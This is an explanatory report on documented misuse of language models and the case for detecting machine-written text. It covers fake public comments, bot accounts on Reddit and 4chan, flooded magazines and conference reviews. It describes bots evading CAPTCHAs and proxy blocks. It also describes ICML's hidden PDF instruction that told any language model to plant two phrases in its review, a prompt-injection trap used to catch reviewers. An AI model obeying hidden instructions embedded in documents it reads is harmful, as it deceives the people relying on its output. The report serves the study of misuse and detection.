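# Documented misuse of language models and the case for detecting machine-written text

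## What counts as misuse, and how machine-written text can be recognised

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt. People use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on language models, for tasks such as writing letters, homework and computer code. Since 2019, some people have also used language models to pose as citizens writing to officials, flood editors with submissions, run fake personas on social media and cheat victims out of money. Researchers usually give this misuse as the reason for building detectors, tools that judge from a text whether a model wrote it. The survey *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* names phishing, disinformation and academic dishonesty in its first paragraph.

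### How a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The council should reject the", a model might give 40% to "proposal", 25% to "plan" and 10% to "application", and spread the remaining 25% over thousands of other tokens. The program running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

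A language model could always pick the most likely token, but that tends to make the writing monotonous, so developers usually leave the choice partly to chance. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the Brookings Institution, compares this to rolling "virtual dice". In one common method, nucleus sampling, the program ranks the candidates, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, and draws at random from those. With a threshold of 75%, only "proposal", "plan" and "application" would remain in the example above. Excluding implausible words keeps the text fluent. Because the draw is random, a thousand runs of one prompt can produce a thousand differently worded letters.

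Before language models, someone who wanted a thousand letters had to write them, pay other people to write them, or send copies that an editor could spot with a simple search. Now the letters cost little more than the computing time. Marchal, Xu and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) that this has changed the costs and incentives of manipulation, even though most of the tricks are old. Srinivasan notes that some scholars think the hard part of disinformation and spam is reaching people, not producing the material. If they are right, cheap text should matter less for propaganda, which still needs an audience, than for journals, where somebody has to open every letter.

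### Deliberate misuse and careless use

Misuse of a language model means deliberately using it to deceive, defraud, harass or overwhelm other people. Marchal and colleagues at Google also exclude accidents, but their broader definition covers images, voices and video, and includes attacks on AI systems themselves.

Careless use is a different problem because the user does not intend to deceive. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and files invented ones without checking may still do real damage. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 19 recent entries in a group made up largely of such failures. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, and a white paper from South Africa's Home Affairs department reportedly cited works that do not exist. Anyone could have caught the invented references by looking them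 up, without knowing whether a model wrote the document.

Some entries are borderline. *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* removed an opinion article after learning that the writer had used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, without disclosing it. Whether that was misuse depends on what the writer meant the editors to believe, and outsiders can rarely establish intent. As a rough guide to proportion, the MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of the incidents in one large database as intentional, but a language model assigns the tags and they cover every kind of AI.

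A case counts as documented when it has a named source, a described use of a model, and evidence that a model was in fact used. The last condition excludes many cases. Many titles in Atherton's list rightly include "purportedly" or "allegedly", because a journalist who sees a suspicious post usually cannot tell what produced it. Better evidence would be logs from the provider (the company that runs the model), an admission, or a stock chatbot phrase that the sender forgot to delete. A detector's score alone is poor evidence. The cases are meant to help settle whether people need detectors and can trust them, so it would be circular to use detectors to decide which cases are real.

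### Where the record comes from

Most counts of AI harm are based on incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects "harms or near harms" and invites anyone to submit a report; Booth (2026), in *TIME*, calls it a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged it with two others and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which clusters news stories. The databases use different definitions of an incident. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that the team could match with their filings to the US securities regulator.

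The databases mostly record what journalists noticed and found worth a story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that cases surface when the harm is highly visible, socially alarming or easy for institutions to recognise, while slow harms such as growing dependency stay hidden. The AI Incident Database (2026) has asked for more reports from non-English sources and says its record covers a fraction of the incidents that occur. Counts can also grow because someone searches one place more closely. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, worked backwards through the local press. Of the 25 influence entries in his roundup for May to July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo. He warns that this reflects where he looked, not how much of the world's political manipulation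 happens there.

Providers' threat reports rest on better evidence, since the company can see the prompts, but they contain only what the company caught. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Detection can depend on tips from other companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the inquiry into a Cambodia-based scam ring began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so one provider may see only part of an operation. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no provider monitors that use.

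Researchers can estimate what share of a large body of text, such as a year of product reviews or conference abstracts, a model wrote. This can reveal misuse that no reporter noticed. But the detector's errors affect the estimate, which covers only collections that researchers can obtain and doesn't identify who is responsible. A high share of machine-written reviews could result from fraud or from many honest customers using a chatbot to tidy their grammar.

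After logs, confessions are the best evidence of whether a model was used. They are also the least representative source, because people confess to prove a point or because they have already been caught, and a fraudster whose scheme is working has no reason to come forward.

### Five kinds of harm

The documented harms fall into five kinds. Covert persuasion is using a model to sway opinion while hiding who is behind the message. Fraud is deception for money or valuable information. Flooding is sending more text than the staff can read to a place that accepts submissions, such as a magazine, a public consultation or an online bookshop. Passing off machine text as one's own work deceives a teacher, an editor or a customer about who wrote it. Abuse covers harassment, threats and sexual exploitation.

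Marchal and colleagues made the first widely used count. They collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, partly with a tool that scans social media and news sites, and recorded the goal and tactics in each. Their categories of goals, like Atherton's more recent groups, match the five kinds only roughly.

| Kind of harm | Marchal and colleagues, 2023–24 (249 in all) | Atherton, May–July 2026 (148 in all) |
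|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Opinion manipulation: 66 | Influence operations: 25 |
| Fraud | Scams and fraud: 45 | Scams and impersonation: 27 |
| Flooding | No separate group; partly in money-making: 51 | No separate group |
| Passing off | No separate group | Partly in failures of formal records: 19 |
| Abuse | Harassment: 16 | Synthetic sexual imagery: 12 |

Neither column measures how common these harms are. Marchal and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of cases (27% for opinion manipulation, for instance), but the underlying figures count tactics, so a case that combined two tactics is counted twice. Of the 249 entries, 37 come from research demonstrations rather than actual attacks. Atherton's 25 influence entries include two in which chatbots wrongly judged authentic images, which is malfunction, not misuse. Neither count has a category for flooding or passing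 off, the harms that editors and teachers complain about most.

Most of the entries are not about text, which is a bigger problem for citing these numbers in favour of text detection. When Marchal and colleagues linked tactics to media, text accounted for 78 of 258 links, or 30%. Impersonating a real person was the most frequent tactic, but text figured in only 3 of its 56 links, and cloned voices and faked video accounted for nearly all the others. Text was the most common medium in scaling and amplification, the mass production and spreading of content, with 24 of 44 links. Newer figures show a similar pattern. TechRound (2026) relays a count by the news site Cybernews in which deepfakes (faked images, audio or video) featured in 179 of the 346 incidents logged for 2025. Part of this surely reflects bias in the sources, since a fake video of a president makes a better news story than a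 fake letter to a regulator. Still, a text detector would not have helped against a cloned voice on the telephone.

Other misuse produces text or code that victims never read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations. Writing malicious code, which runs on the victim's machine, is one of the tasks at which models are particularly good. Influence operations also use models for internal work that their audiences don't see. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to strip links, format data for worksheets, polish internal work reports and write code for automating logins.

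Misuse of a language model can also involve text written by people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with help from the model. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local staff who did not know who employed them. Even a perfect detector would have cleared those articles, although the operation was deceiving its readers.

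### Three ways to recognise machine text

There are three ways to recognise machine-written text that reaches a reader. A classifier looks for statistical or stylistic traces in text that carries no deliberate mark, such as an unusually steady run of words that a model would rank as likely. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider creates by biasing the model's word choices, and a holder of the secret key can test for it. The third way is to match a suspect passage against the provider's records, which works only if the provider has stored what its model wrote and lets someone search it.

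All three can err, and three numbers describe how badly. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of examined texts that are machine-written, so it depends on the texts rather than the detector.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters, of which a model wrote 500, a base rate of 5%. The editor's detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the 500 machine-written letters and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. That makes 545 flagged letters, and about one in six of the accusations is false. Now let the base rate fall to 1% and leave the detector as it is. It flags 90 machine-written letters and 99 human ones, so more than half of the people it accuses wrote their own letters. In general, with detection rate *d*, false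 positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A detector that sounds excellent can be useless where few people cheat. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is low enough for spam filtering or education.

Editors, teachers, companies and lawmakers must decide how to respond to this misuse, and whether any response requires telling machine text from human text. One view is that editors, teachers and readers need their own detectors, because they often have only the text to judge by. Another is that model makers should mark text as their models generate it. People who doubt that text reveals enough about its origin want providers and platforms to monitor accounts and behaviour instead. Others favour rules against conduct such as lying to a consultation or overwhelming an editor with submissions, regardless of whether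 a person or a machine wrote the text.

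## The first reported cases, 2019 to 2022, and the detectors built in response

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It cites no case of anyone using a language model for these purposes. The company was extrapolating from what GPT-2 could write and from the fake accounts and organised trolling that political groups already used.

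OpenAI reported that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good passage, and that only about half of its passages were reasonable even on subjects well covered in its training data, such as Brexit. It also reported that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. A spammer could still use the model by discarding the bad passages.

The first version OpenAI published was 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger ones followed in May, August and November 2019. The company called this a staged release, meant to let people study each version before a more capable one came out. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could build an equivalent model, so the delay could only give people more time. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

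Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public online forums. In a follow-up report that year, it said people had discussed misusing GPT-2 but it had found no evidence of anyone doing so. This was weak reassurance, since fraudsters rarely announce themselves and only selected partners had the strongest version until November. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power.

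### GLTR, Grover and OpenAI's own detector

Researchers did not wait for a case before building detectors. In June 2019, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush published GLTR, a tool that colours each word of a text by how predictable it is and leaves the verdict to the reader. It works through the text one word at a time:

1. GLTR feeds everything before the word to a language model, such as the small GPT-2.
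2. The model assigns its usual probabilities to the possible next tokens.
3. GLTR sorts those tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the word that the text really contains.
4. It colours the word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000, and purple if it ranks lower.

After "The council should reject the", the word "proposal" would be green. An angry resident who wrote "boondoggle" would probably get purple.

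The colours help identify machine-written text because programs can be restricted to likely words. OpenAI produced its published GPT-2 samples with top-k sampling, which discards all but the *k* most likely tokens at each step. If *k* is 40, every token in the output ranks in the top 40. A reader who checks that text with the same model will see only green and yellow, whereas text written by people has an unlikely word, marked in another colour, every few lines.

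In a test with students, GLTR's colours raised the detection rate from 54% to 72%. But formulaic human prose also comes out mostly green, so it can look machine-written. Machine text can contain red and purple words too if the user lets the program choose less likely words. The colours are also less informative if the model doing the checking differs a lot from the one that wrote the text.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover slightly earlier, in May 2019. They trained a model on news articles to write fake ones from a headline, and human raters found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team then turned the same network into a detector. They added a special end marker to whole articles and trained the network further to classify each article, at that marker, as human-written or machine-written.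 The detector was 92% accurate on Grover's own articles, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models and 50% for guessing.

Zellers and colleagues offered two explanations for why the model that generated the fake articles was also the best at detecting them. The first is that a model is trained to continue human text but generates an article by continuing its own, so small oddities build up and the article drifts away from anything a person would write. The second is that excluding unlikely words during generation reduces this drift, but the absence of those words also distinguishes the text from human writing. To detect that absence, a detector has to identify where the cutoff fell, and a network that ranks words the same way as the generator is well placed to do so.

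If that is right, developers should publish their generators so that others can build detectors from them, though anyone can also use a published generator to write fake news. OpenAI noted in its 2019 timeline that the Grover team had not released the large versions of its model. But when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, it said it was including the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, partly to help with detection.

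In May, OpenAI also published about 250,000 GPT-2 samples for each model size and sampling setting, along with a simple baseline detector that used only the words and word pairs in a text. The detector's accuracy on unrestricted output fell from about 88% for the smallest model to about 74% for the largest. With top-k sampling, which restricts the model's word choice to produce cleaner prose, those figures rose to about 97% and 93%.

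OpenAI released a stronger detector in November. The company trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but isn't designed to write it, to tell GPT-2's output from human web pages. It reached about 95% accuracy on the full GPT-2, which counts somewhat against the Grover argument, because RoBERTa's design differs from GPT-2's. OpenAI still considered this too low for the detector to be used alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about the text's source.

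All these figures describe performance against GPT-2 and Grover, which far more capable models replaced years ago, so the classifiers that teachers and editors use today need their own tests.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid in Idaho

The first well-measured case began a few days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, had seen how hard advocacy groups work to get good public comments on proposed US regulations. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he wanted federal agencies to understand how easily someone could fake such comments.

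People had already faked public comments on an enormous scale without language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour some websites over others. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* cites an analysis that attributed 96% of them to search-and-replace. The campaigns wrote a template sentence with several slots and a few interchangeable phrases for each. Eight slots with three phrases apiece give 3⁸, or 6,561, different sentences. Analysts could easily see the template once they lined the sentences up, but a language model doesn't need one.

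Weiss chose Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He downloaded 18,896 real comments on similar proposals in 17 other states and replaced the names of each state, its big cities and its governor with Idaho, Boise and Governor Little. He then used these comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February as the safe version.

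The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 and kept 1,001, or about half, which was roughly consistent with OpenAI's description of the model. Some of the comments he kept made policy arguments about cost or red tape. Others described invented experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. A program on an old laptop pasted them into the government's web form at random intervals between 26 and 30 October 2019. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received.

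Nobody at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which ran the consultation, is known to have suspected the text. The website started refusing connections from Weiss's laptop after 897 comments, but he couldn't tell whether the agency or a contractor's system had blocked it. He sent the remaining 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The agency learned of the experiment from Weiss, who reported it on the first working day after comments closed. He had put a short tag on every fake comment so that staff could find and remove them, and they did. Weiss stood to gain only a paper from the experiment, which did no lasting harm.

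Weiss also tested whether people could recognise the comments. He recruited respondents online and first showed them six comments, three of which were obviously machine-made. The 108 people who got at least five right then judged 20 more, drawn at random from 50 machine and 50 human comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

Respondents flagged 31% of the machine comments as machine-written, and wrongly flagged 33% of the human ones. Typos, stray brackets and capital letters made human comments look machine-written, and several commenters had forgotten to delete the words "Insert Comment Here" from a form letter.

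Some of the test's conditions made the generated comments harder to detect. Weiss had picked the best ones by hand, they were all under 500 characters, and respondents spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. An official with time to read the whole file might have done better, but one facing thousands of comments doesn't have much longer than 13.5 seconds for each. An attacker could also pick the best comments by hand, since one person can discard half of a model's output in an afternoon. Weiss put the cost of such an attack at under $100.

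OpenAI released its full detector the week after Weiss submitted his last fake comment. Suppose it had flagged 95% of Weiss's comments and wrongly flagged 5% of the 809 others. It would have caught 951 fakes and wrongly flagged about 40 comments from real people, so 96% of its flags would have been correct. If only 5% of the comments had been fake, the base rate in the newspaper example, half of its flags would have been wrong. These assumed rates are generous, because OpenAI had trained its detector on ordinary GPT-2 output and Weiss had retrained his model on Medicaid comments.

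To make it harder to submit comments in bulk, Weiss recommended that agencies add CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and consider sending a confirmation code to each commenter's phone or email. He admitted that determined attackers get around both. Wisconsin Watch (2023) reports that the agency added safeguards in response to the study but wouldn't describe them.

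### GPT-3 on Hacker News and AskReddit

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently from its predecessor, GPT-2. From June 2020, it let approved developers and researchers send prompts to the model on OpenAI's own servers, so it could monitor their use and revoke their access. Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, was not approved, but he found a PhD student who was, and within hours he had used that student's access to create a blog of GPT-3's writing.

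Porr wrote a headline and an introduction, had GPT-3 generate several versions of the article, and posted the best one under the name Adolos. His first post, a self-help piece about overthinking, reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that the post received nearly 200 upvotes and more than 70 comments, and that the blog drew 26,000 views and 60 subscribers in total.

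Porr then revealed the trick himself. He said that only one person had noticed, though *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* describes other users voting down commenters who guessed. He was trying to prove a point about GPT-3, and the harm was some wasted reading time. He proved a little less than he thought, because he supplied the headlines, which are most of what people see on Hacker News, and nobody had asked readers whether a human wrote the articles. A couple of hundred upvotes for a pleasant piece of advice don't show that as many people examined it and judged it human.

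The account that appeared on Reddit that autumn is a better test, because its operator never admitted to running it. The account, thegentlemetre, answered questions for over a week on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) says it posted once a minute. At that rate it would have made about 10,000 posts in a week, but the reports mention only hundreds, so it must have posted in bursts.

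A bot that posed as a human on Reddit for a week drew suspicion because it posted so quickly. Gizmodo reported that some of its long replies arrived within a minute of the question. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes the user who asked how anyone could post "so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, followed this up, thought the writing resembled GPT-3's and said so on a forum about the model.

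A reader there recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app that ran on GPT-3. The replies tended to be six paragraphs long, the app's limit, and a few contained the label "Phil. AI:" in the middle of the text. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the posts came from his product and shut off the bot's access. He told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the phone version to get past its CAPTCHA.

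Most of the posts were harmless, including a popular one about people living in lift shafts, but one replied to a user who had asked formerly suicidal Redditors for advice. In it, the bot credited its survival to loving parents and some fantastic teachers. The Next Web found that the post had received 157 upvotes and heartfelt replies. The advice was bland, and nobody reported that it had hurt anyone, but people in distress had confided in a program that had made up its past. The AI Incident Database lists the operator as unknown. The bot may have been an unannounced demonstration or a prank, and nothing suggests that anyone made money from it.

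### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released one about a bot he had run on 4chan. He built it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight model, on several years of posts from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. *AI Bot Let Loose on 4chan's /pol*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, says that the bot posted on the board thousands of times and accounted for 10% of its posts for a day. The bot also got past 4chan's CAPTCHA.

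Other users gradually realized that a bot was writing the posts. The first clue was that the posts all seemed to come from the Seychelles, an unusual source of 4chan posts, because Kilcher had routed them through an intermediary server. He adjusted the bot and restarted it. Nobody could cut off his access to the model, as Philosopher AI's developer had done with the Reddit account, because Kilcher was running it himself.

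Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised an open letter condemning the deployment as irresponsible, and hundreds of researchers signed it. Kilcher called the project a prank and said that critics hadn't shown him a concrete instance of harm. The damage done by the bot is hard to separate from the damage the board does on an ordinary day, but that defends only his choice of board. He had still deceived thousands of people without their consent, and had used thousands of racist posts to do it. Weiss, by contrast, had taken advice from Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, on running his experiment ethically, and before he began he had arranged to undo it.

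### What OpenAI found among its own users

These four cases became public, three of them partly because someone wanted an audience, but OpenAI could see much more. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, describes two years of watching how customers used GPT-3. The company had expected influence operations above all, and had focused its rules and monitoring on misleading political content and on malicious code written with a sister model, Codex. It said it had stopped "hundreds of actors", whose misuse was much more varied. The two examples it gave of misuse it had underestimated were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

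The medical spam is the clearest case from these years of people using a language model to deceive for gain. OpenAI gave no names and did not say what first exposed the spammers, so nobody can trace the case further. It also gave no counts for each kind of misuse, though it said it was looking into sharing statistics.

OpenAI had also wrongly expected misuse to take the form of long misleading articles, like those earlier propagandists had written by hand, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. When it relaxed the cap for a few customers, it found that the cap had had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts could be the greater danger, because they can make someone else's misleading article look popular. Short posts are also the hardest texts for a detector to judge, because they contain so few words.

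OpenAI found some propagandists among its users, but few. It had set up its monitoring to look for them, so the small number is unlikely to be due only to a failure to look. A careful operation could have hidden among ordinary customers, or used GPT-2 or GPT-J, which OpenAI couldn't monitor. Still, three years after OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of automated deception, nobody had documented a large propaganda campaign that ran on a language model.

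GLTR, Grover and OpenAI's classifier all date from 2019, when OpenAI's own search had found discussion of misuse but no confirmed examples. Weiss's respondents suggest that people needed help telling machine text from human text. Yet no detector played a known part in exposing the Idaho comments, Porr's blog, thegentlemetre or GPT-4chan. Two of the operators confessed, and users caught the other two by noticing how fast an account was typing and where its posts seemed to come from.

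## The view that editors, teachers and readers need detectors of their own

Each of the four cases that became public between 2019 and 2022 involved a single operator, and getting access to a good model took some skill or connections. OpenAI removed that obstacle on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT free to anyone with a browser. Within a week, a large website had more machine-written posts than its volunteers could check.

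The argument for giving readers their own detectors starts from the effort of writing. A short story takes days, a review of a scientific paper takes an afternoon, and a letter to a regulator takes half an hour. Magazines, conferences and agencies could accept writing from anyone because the work deterred people who weren't serious. An official who received 200 individually worded letters could assume that roughly 200 people cared. US law on rulemaking relies on a similar assumption. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the law may go wrong by treating writing "as a proxy for intellectual engagement" now that models have made reading, summarising and drafting easy.

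Providers are badly placed to restore that filter. A provider can see what its own users generate but not what arrives in a magazine's inbox, and the editor doesn't know which provider to ask about a suspicious story. If the sender used an open-weight model, there is no provider to ask. A tool that analyzes only the text works on any submission, and the editor can run it without anyone's cooperation.

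### Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions and earn points when readers vote for their answers. The site's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, after users had posted thousands of them. The answers looked competent but were often wrong. Producing one took seconds, while finding the mistake took a careful read by someone who knew the subject. The moderators blamed people who were trying out ChatGPT without the expertise or willingness to check its answers. That is mostly careless use, although anyone collecting points for answers they couldn't have written was also deceiving readers. The flood of plausible, wrong answers was the only early sign of ChatGPT use that the moderators mentioned.

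The ban was hard to enforce because moderators had to decide which answers a model had written. Some used detectors, but in May 2023 the company told them to stop because it believed they were accusing too many honest users. Many moderators went on strike the following month, partly because they thought the company had left them unable to remove machine-written answers.

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, pays 12 cents a word and considers stories from anyone. Neil Clarke, its editor, used to ban around ten people in a typical month, mostly for plagiarism. He banned about 100 in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February, nearly all for sending machine-written stories. About 700 genuine stories arrived in the same 20 days. He closed submissions on 20 February and reopened them in March. Clarke blamed websites and videos that promoted ChatGPT as a way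 to make easy money. He said the stories had obvious patterns, but he didn't describe them, to avoid helping the people who sent them.

Clarke considered detectors but rejected them, writing that they made mistakes in both directions and cost more than short fiction magazines could afford. His decision counts against the view that editors need detectors, since he is the editor its supporters cite most. But he was judging the tools of early 2023, and a detector's flags are more reliable when a larger share of submissions is machine-written. Among the submissions Clarke received, the newspaper's detector from the earlier example would have flagged 450 of the 500 machine-written stories and 7 of the 700 human ones. More than 98% of its flags would have been correct, compared with about 83% at the newspaper.

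### Machine-made news sites

Some people publish machine-written news sites to earn money from advertising. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified 49 of them in May 2023. Its count reached 1,271 two years later and passed 2,000 in October 2025. NewsGuard counts only sites that publish a substantial amount of machine-written material with little human oversight and without telling readers. The first clue was usually a chatbot error message that the owner had failed to delete, and all of the first 49 sites had published at least one. One of those sites, which covered celebrity deaths, announced that President Biden had died, and the article continued with a chatbot's apology for not being able to complete the request.

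Searching for error messages only finds owners who don't proofread. To find the others, Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric of Stanford University trained a classifier for *Machine-Made Media* (2024) and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share of articles it flagged rose by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on sites known for misinformation. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was because the starting shares were small. Small sites accounted for most of the increase, and large mainstream sites had no matching jump when ChatGPT was released. The classifier could not detect whether an article was false or whether an editor had checked it.

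### Peer reviews at two conferences

Machine learning conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and authors depend on those reviews to get published. In late 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University began to suspect that a model had written some of the reviews he received from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the first clues were unusual wordiness and requests for non-standard statistical analyses. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram, a company that sells a detector, took up his offer.

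Pangram scanned 75,800 peer reviews and classed 21% of them, or about 15,900, as fully machine-written. More than half showed some sign of AI use. The reviewers presumably wanted to get through a chore, but authors may have received verdicts that no researcher had reached. No reader could have compared that many reviews by eye, so this case supports the argument for detectors better than the Clarkesworld case does. However, Pangram sells the detector, and for most of the reviews it classed as machine-written, the detector's score is the only evidence.

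ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, ICLR said it would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to examine, and would reject a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. ICLR later reported that it had run two detectors on each of the 76,139 reviews behind its final decisions, and had told the researchers supervising each paper which reviews both tools had classed as entirely machine-written. The supervisors treated a flag, like extreme shortness, as one possible sign of a poor review.

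ICLR's organisers also checked the papers with a program that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. It often raised false alarms, for instance when an author had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each paper it flagged. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, without having to judge whether a model had written the paper.

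The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) instead used hidden instructions to detect reviews written with language models. It assigned its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies, and those under the stricter one had agreed not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The list yields about 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer would almost never use the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy at 0.0001.

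The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a model. Many reviewers had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those caught. The trap was easy to get round, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the result.

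ICML's evidence is much stronger than a score from a general text detector, which it did not use. But its method worked because the organisers had supplied the document that a cheating reviewer would feed to the model. A teacher can do the same with an assignment sheet. Clarke had no such document to supply, because people who sent him stories could write their own prompts.

### Public comments in other people's names

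Public consultations seem an obvious target for large numbers of machine-written comments, as Weiss had shown in Idaho. Several suspicious comment campaigns came to light in 2025 and 2026, and some used real people's names without their consent. There is no good evidence that a language model wrote the comments in any of these campaigns.

The largest campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Insiders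 told the newspaper that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue if the rules passed.

The volume made staff suspicious, because most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura adds in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. Those replies are enough to suspect that someone misused names, but far too few to estimate how often. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura and the Los Angeles Times that the company didn't use AI in this campaign. Critics doubt him, and according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), state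 politicians have asked for an investigation.

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received at least 85 letters from a software company that uses AI, as Green reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for the campaign against a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The regulators' staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. Takemura reports that ten people named as senders denied writing the letters, but that it is unclear whether the letters were machine-written.

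Other campaigns used older methods. In July 2026, 2,072 comments appeared in support of a proposed US rule requiring transgender gun buyers to state their sex at birth. The Advocate's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* shows that they followed one template, with a phrase such as "I applaud" followed by "this", one or two adjectives and a synonym for "policy". Kate Gray, a security engineer, noticed the pattern, and reporters then used 60 lines of code to find the comments that matched it. Each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times, which is what a program would produce by choosing at random. Some of the names matched real people and others appeared in obituaries. The reporters couldn't rule out that supporters had used a text generator themselves.

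Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a change to retirement savings rules. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people. Bloomberg found five cases in which the supposed sender or their family said the sender hadn't submitted the comment. Nobody identified the organisers of either template campaign.

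A classifier might well have labeled these templates human-written, since a person probably wrote them. The officials needed to know whether the named senders had agreed, and the South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Even so, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying some agencies are considering systems to screen out machine-written comments.

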